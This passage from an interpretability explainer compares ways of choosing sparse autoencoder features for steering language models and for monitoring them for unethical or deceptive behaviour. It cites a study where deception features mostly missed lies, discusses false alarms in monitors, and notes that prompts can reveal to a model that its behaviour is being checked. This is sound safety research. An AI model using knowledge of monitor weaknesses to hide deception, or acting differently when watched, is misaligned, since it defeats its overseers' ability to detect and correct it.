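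They report that this method beats the output score by 52.5% on average, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over steering without feature selection. In a direct comparison, its average steering scores were 41%, 37% and 13% higher on the three models. The researchers also tested several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, which probably makes the method look better than it would in practice.

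For ethics features, the confidence measure has the same weakness as the output score. A feature that makes the model almost certain to start with "I'm sorry" would rank very high.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide some evidence for input-side labels. They replaced automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, they looked for features active on a large share of the tokens in tagged posts and rarely active in other posts. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with up to 50 of the best matches per forum.

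In several forums, steering did about as well as the AxBench figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting. The researchers also used the output score to filter features, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference. The results surprised them, since a feature can be associated with a topic without causing anything.

So a good input-side label can be a useful guide to steering, at least for topics. Steering with a "baseball" feature succeeds if the model talks about baseball. But if amplifying an "unethical" feature makes the model talk about ethics, it might be refusing, lecturing, writing a villain or planning something bad. Matching features to tagged posts about ethics wouldn't show which of these amplification produces. The method also keeps only the clearest matches for common tags, so its success may not extend to rarer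 or vaguer concepts.

### Correlation and effect

A related shortcut is to look for features whose activation correlates with a behaviour, such as refusing, but this can mislead because two features can correlate equally well with a behaviour that only one of them causes. Suppose features P and Q always fire together on harmful requests, and the model's refusal depends only on Q. Refusal then correlates equally well with both, but amplifying P does not make the model refuse more.

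*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a more general version of this. Ordinary prompts reveal how the output depends on the model's internal state only along the directions in which that state naturally varies. If steering pushes the state in another direction, correlations from those prompts can't determine the size or even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model.

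With access to the model's weights, a researcher can estimate the effect from a gradient instead. If F is the output of interest and α is the steering strength, then for small changes

change in F ≈ α (d_i · ∇F)

One backward pass gives the gradient ∇F for a prompt. Multiplying it by the decoder directions gives an estimate for every feature in the SAE at that layer.

Guo and colleagues tested both approaches on four models, using tasks such as naming capital cities and doing simple arithmetic. They removed single features and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. The gradient was right in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect, and the correlation-based prediction was right in only 17–35%.

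The second range is low, given that a coin flip would get 50%. The correlations used each feature's activation at the last token only, and many features never fire there. For those features the prediction was zero, which the researchers counted as wrong. This explains part of the poor result, but probably not all of it. Few features in Llama-3.1-8B had this problem, and the sign still matched only 35% of the time, though that figure comes from a small sample.

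In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a correlation-like score ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are.

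The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest natural activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, its estimate of the effect was off by more than half for most features. Many of the published refusal results use strong amplification, whose effects have to be measured by running the model.

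For ethics features, the main advantage of the gradient is that the researcher can choose F. F could be the log-odds of "wrong" against "acceptable" in a forced-choice question, or the log-odds of starting a reply with a refusal. A feature with a large estimated effect on refusal and almost none on the verdict is probably promoting wording. The output score can't show this difference because it uses only the feature's own projected words.

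### Choosing a feature to monitor

A monitor needs to fire when the concept is present and not otherwise, so it should be chosen using the input-side description. The label is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the final choice should depend on how well each one separates positive from negative in labelled examples taken from the setting where the monitor will run. The output score is irrelevant, and using it could lead to the wrong feature, because features with high output scores often don't fire on the words they promote.

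The examples should include near misses and, if possible, a realistic share of harmless text. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of unethical passages and 5% of the rest. If only 1% of passages are unethical, about 85% of its alarms are false. On AxBench, SAE features chosen by label had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.70–0.78 when half the passages were positive, but only 0.24–0.32 when about 1% were. The score for the difference between averages fell less, from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79. To account for rarity, Jørgensen and Hansen calculate F1 as though only one post in a thousand carried the tag. This heavily penalises features that fire too often, which would suit many monitors.

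Simpler detectors, including a word count, are also worth comparing with the feature. If a direction made from the difference between averages detects unethical requests better, there is little reason to prefer the SAE feature, unless nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour or the monitor has to cover thousands of concepts at once.

A feature that works in one setting may fail in another. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), deception features mostly missed lies, but SAE activations clearly separated replies that went along with insider trading from replies that refused. The researchers suggest that SAEs may be better at detecting violations in structured domains than lies in social situations. Another possible explanation is that refusals use different words from other replies, which would make them easy to separate in any domain.

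Output-side evidence helps when the aim is to catch the model doing something, not just processing text about it. The two desperation features activated on similar text, so labels wouldn't have helped to choose between them. Downstream connections suggested which one was involved in acting on desperation, and Goel and colleagues propose using such evidence to decide which features deserve attention. A feature chosen this way would still need testing on examples of the behaviour, since a feature that causes an action when amplified may not fire every time the model takes that action.

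### Choosing a feature to steer

For steering, the best description of a feature is a record of what happened when someone amplified it in the same model, on similar prompts and at a similar strength. The next best is a list of the words it promotes. The feature's label is mainly useful for finding candidates.

The researcher should first describe the desired behaviour specifically enough to test, such as "declines to help with fraud but still answers questions about invoices" rather than "more ethical". A gradient can then narrow the dictionary to features that seem to affect that behaviour, whatever their labels. For the leading candidates, the researcher should read the words each feature promotes, look at its downstream features if SAEs for later layers are available, and amplify it over a range of strengths.

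Khan and colleagues found features in crowded regions easier to steer, but much of that effect may come from neighbouring features, so easy steering isn't always a good sign. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that choosing features by activation statistics is not the best approach to steering, and that deliberately adding features with similar representations improves the results. When features are steered together like this, the account has to describe the whole set, because the combined effect may not match that of any one feature.

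The final comparison should be between steering and a plain prompt. Prompting outperformed every SAE method in the AxBench results above, often by a wide margin, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. If the aim is just to make a model decline certain requests, a prompt will probably work better and have fewer side effects. Amplifying an ethics feature makes more sense for learning what the feature does, or when a prompt would spoil the test, for example by revealing that the model's behaviour is being checked.
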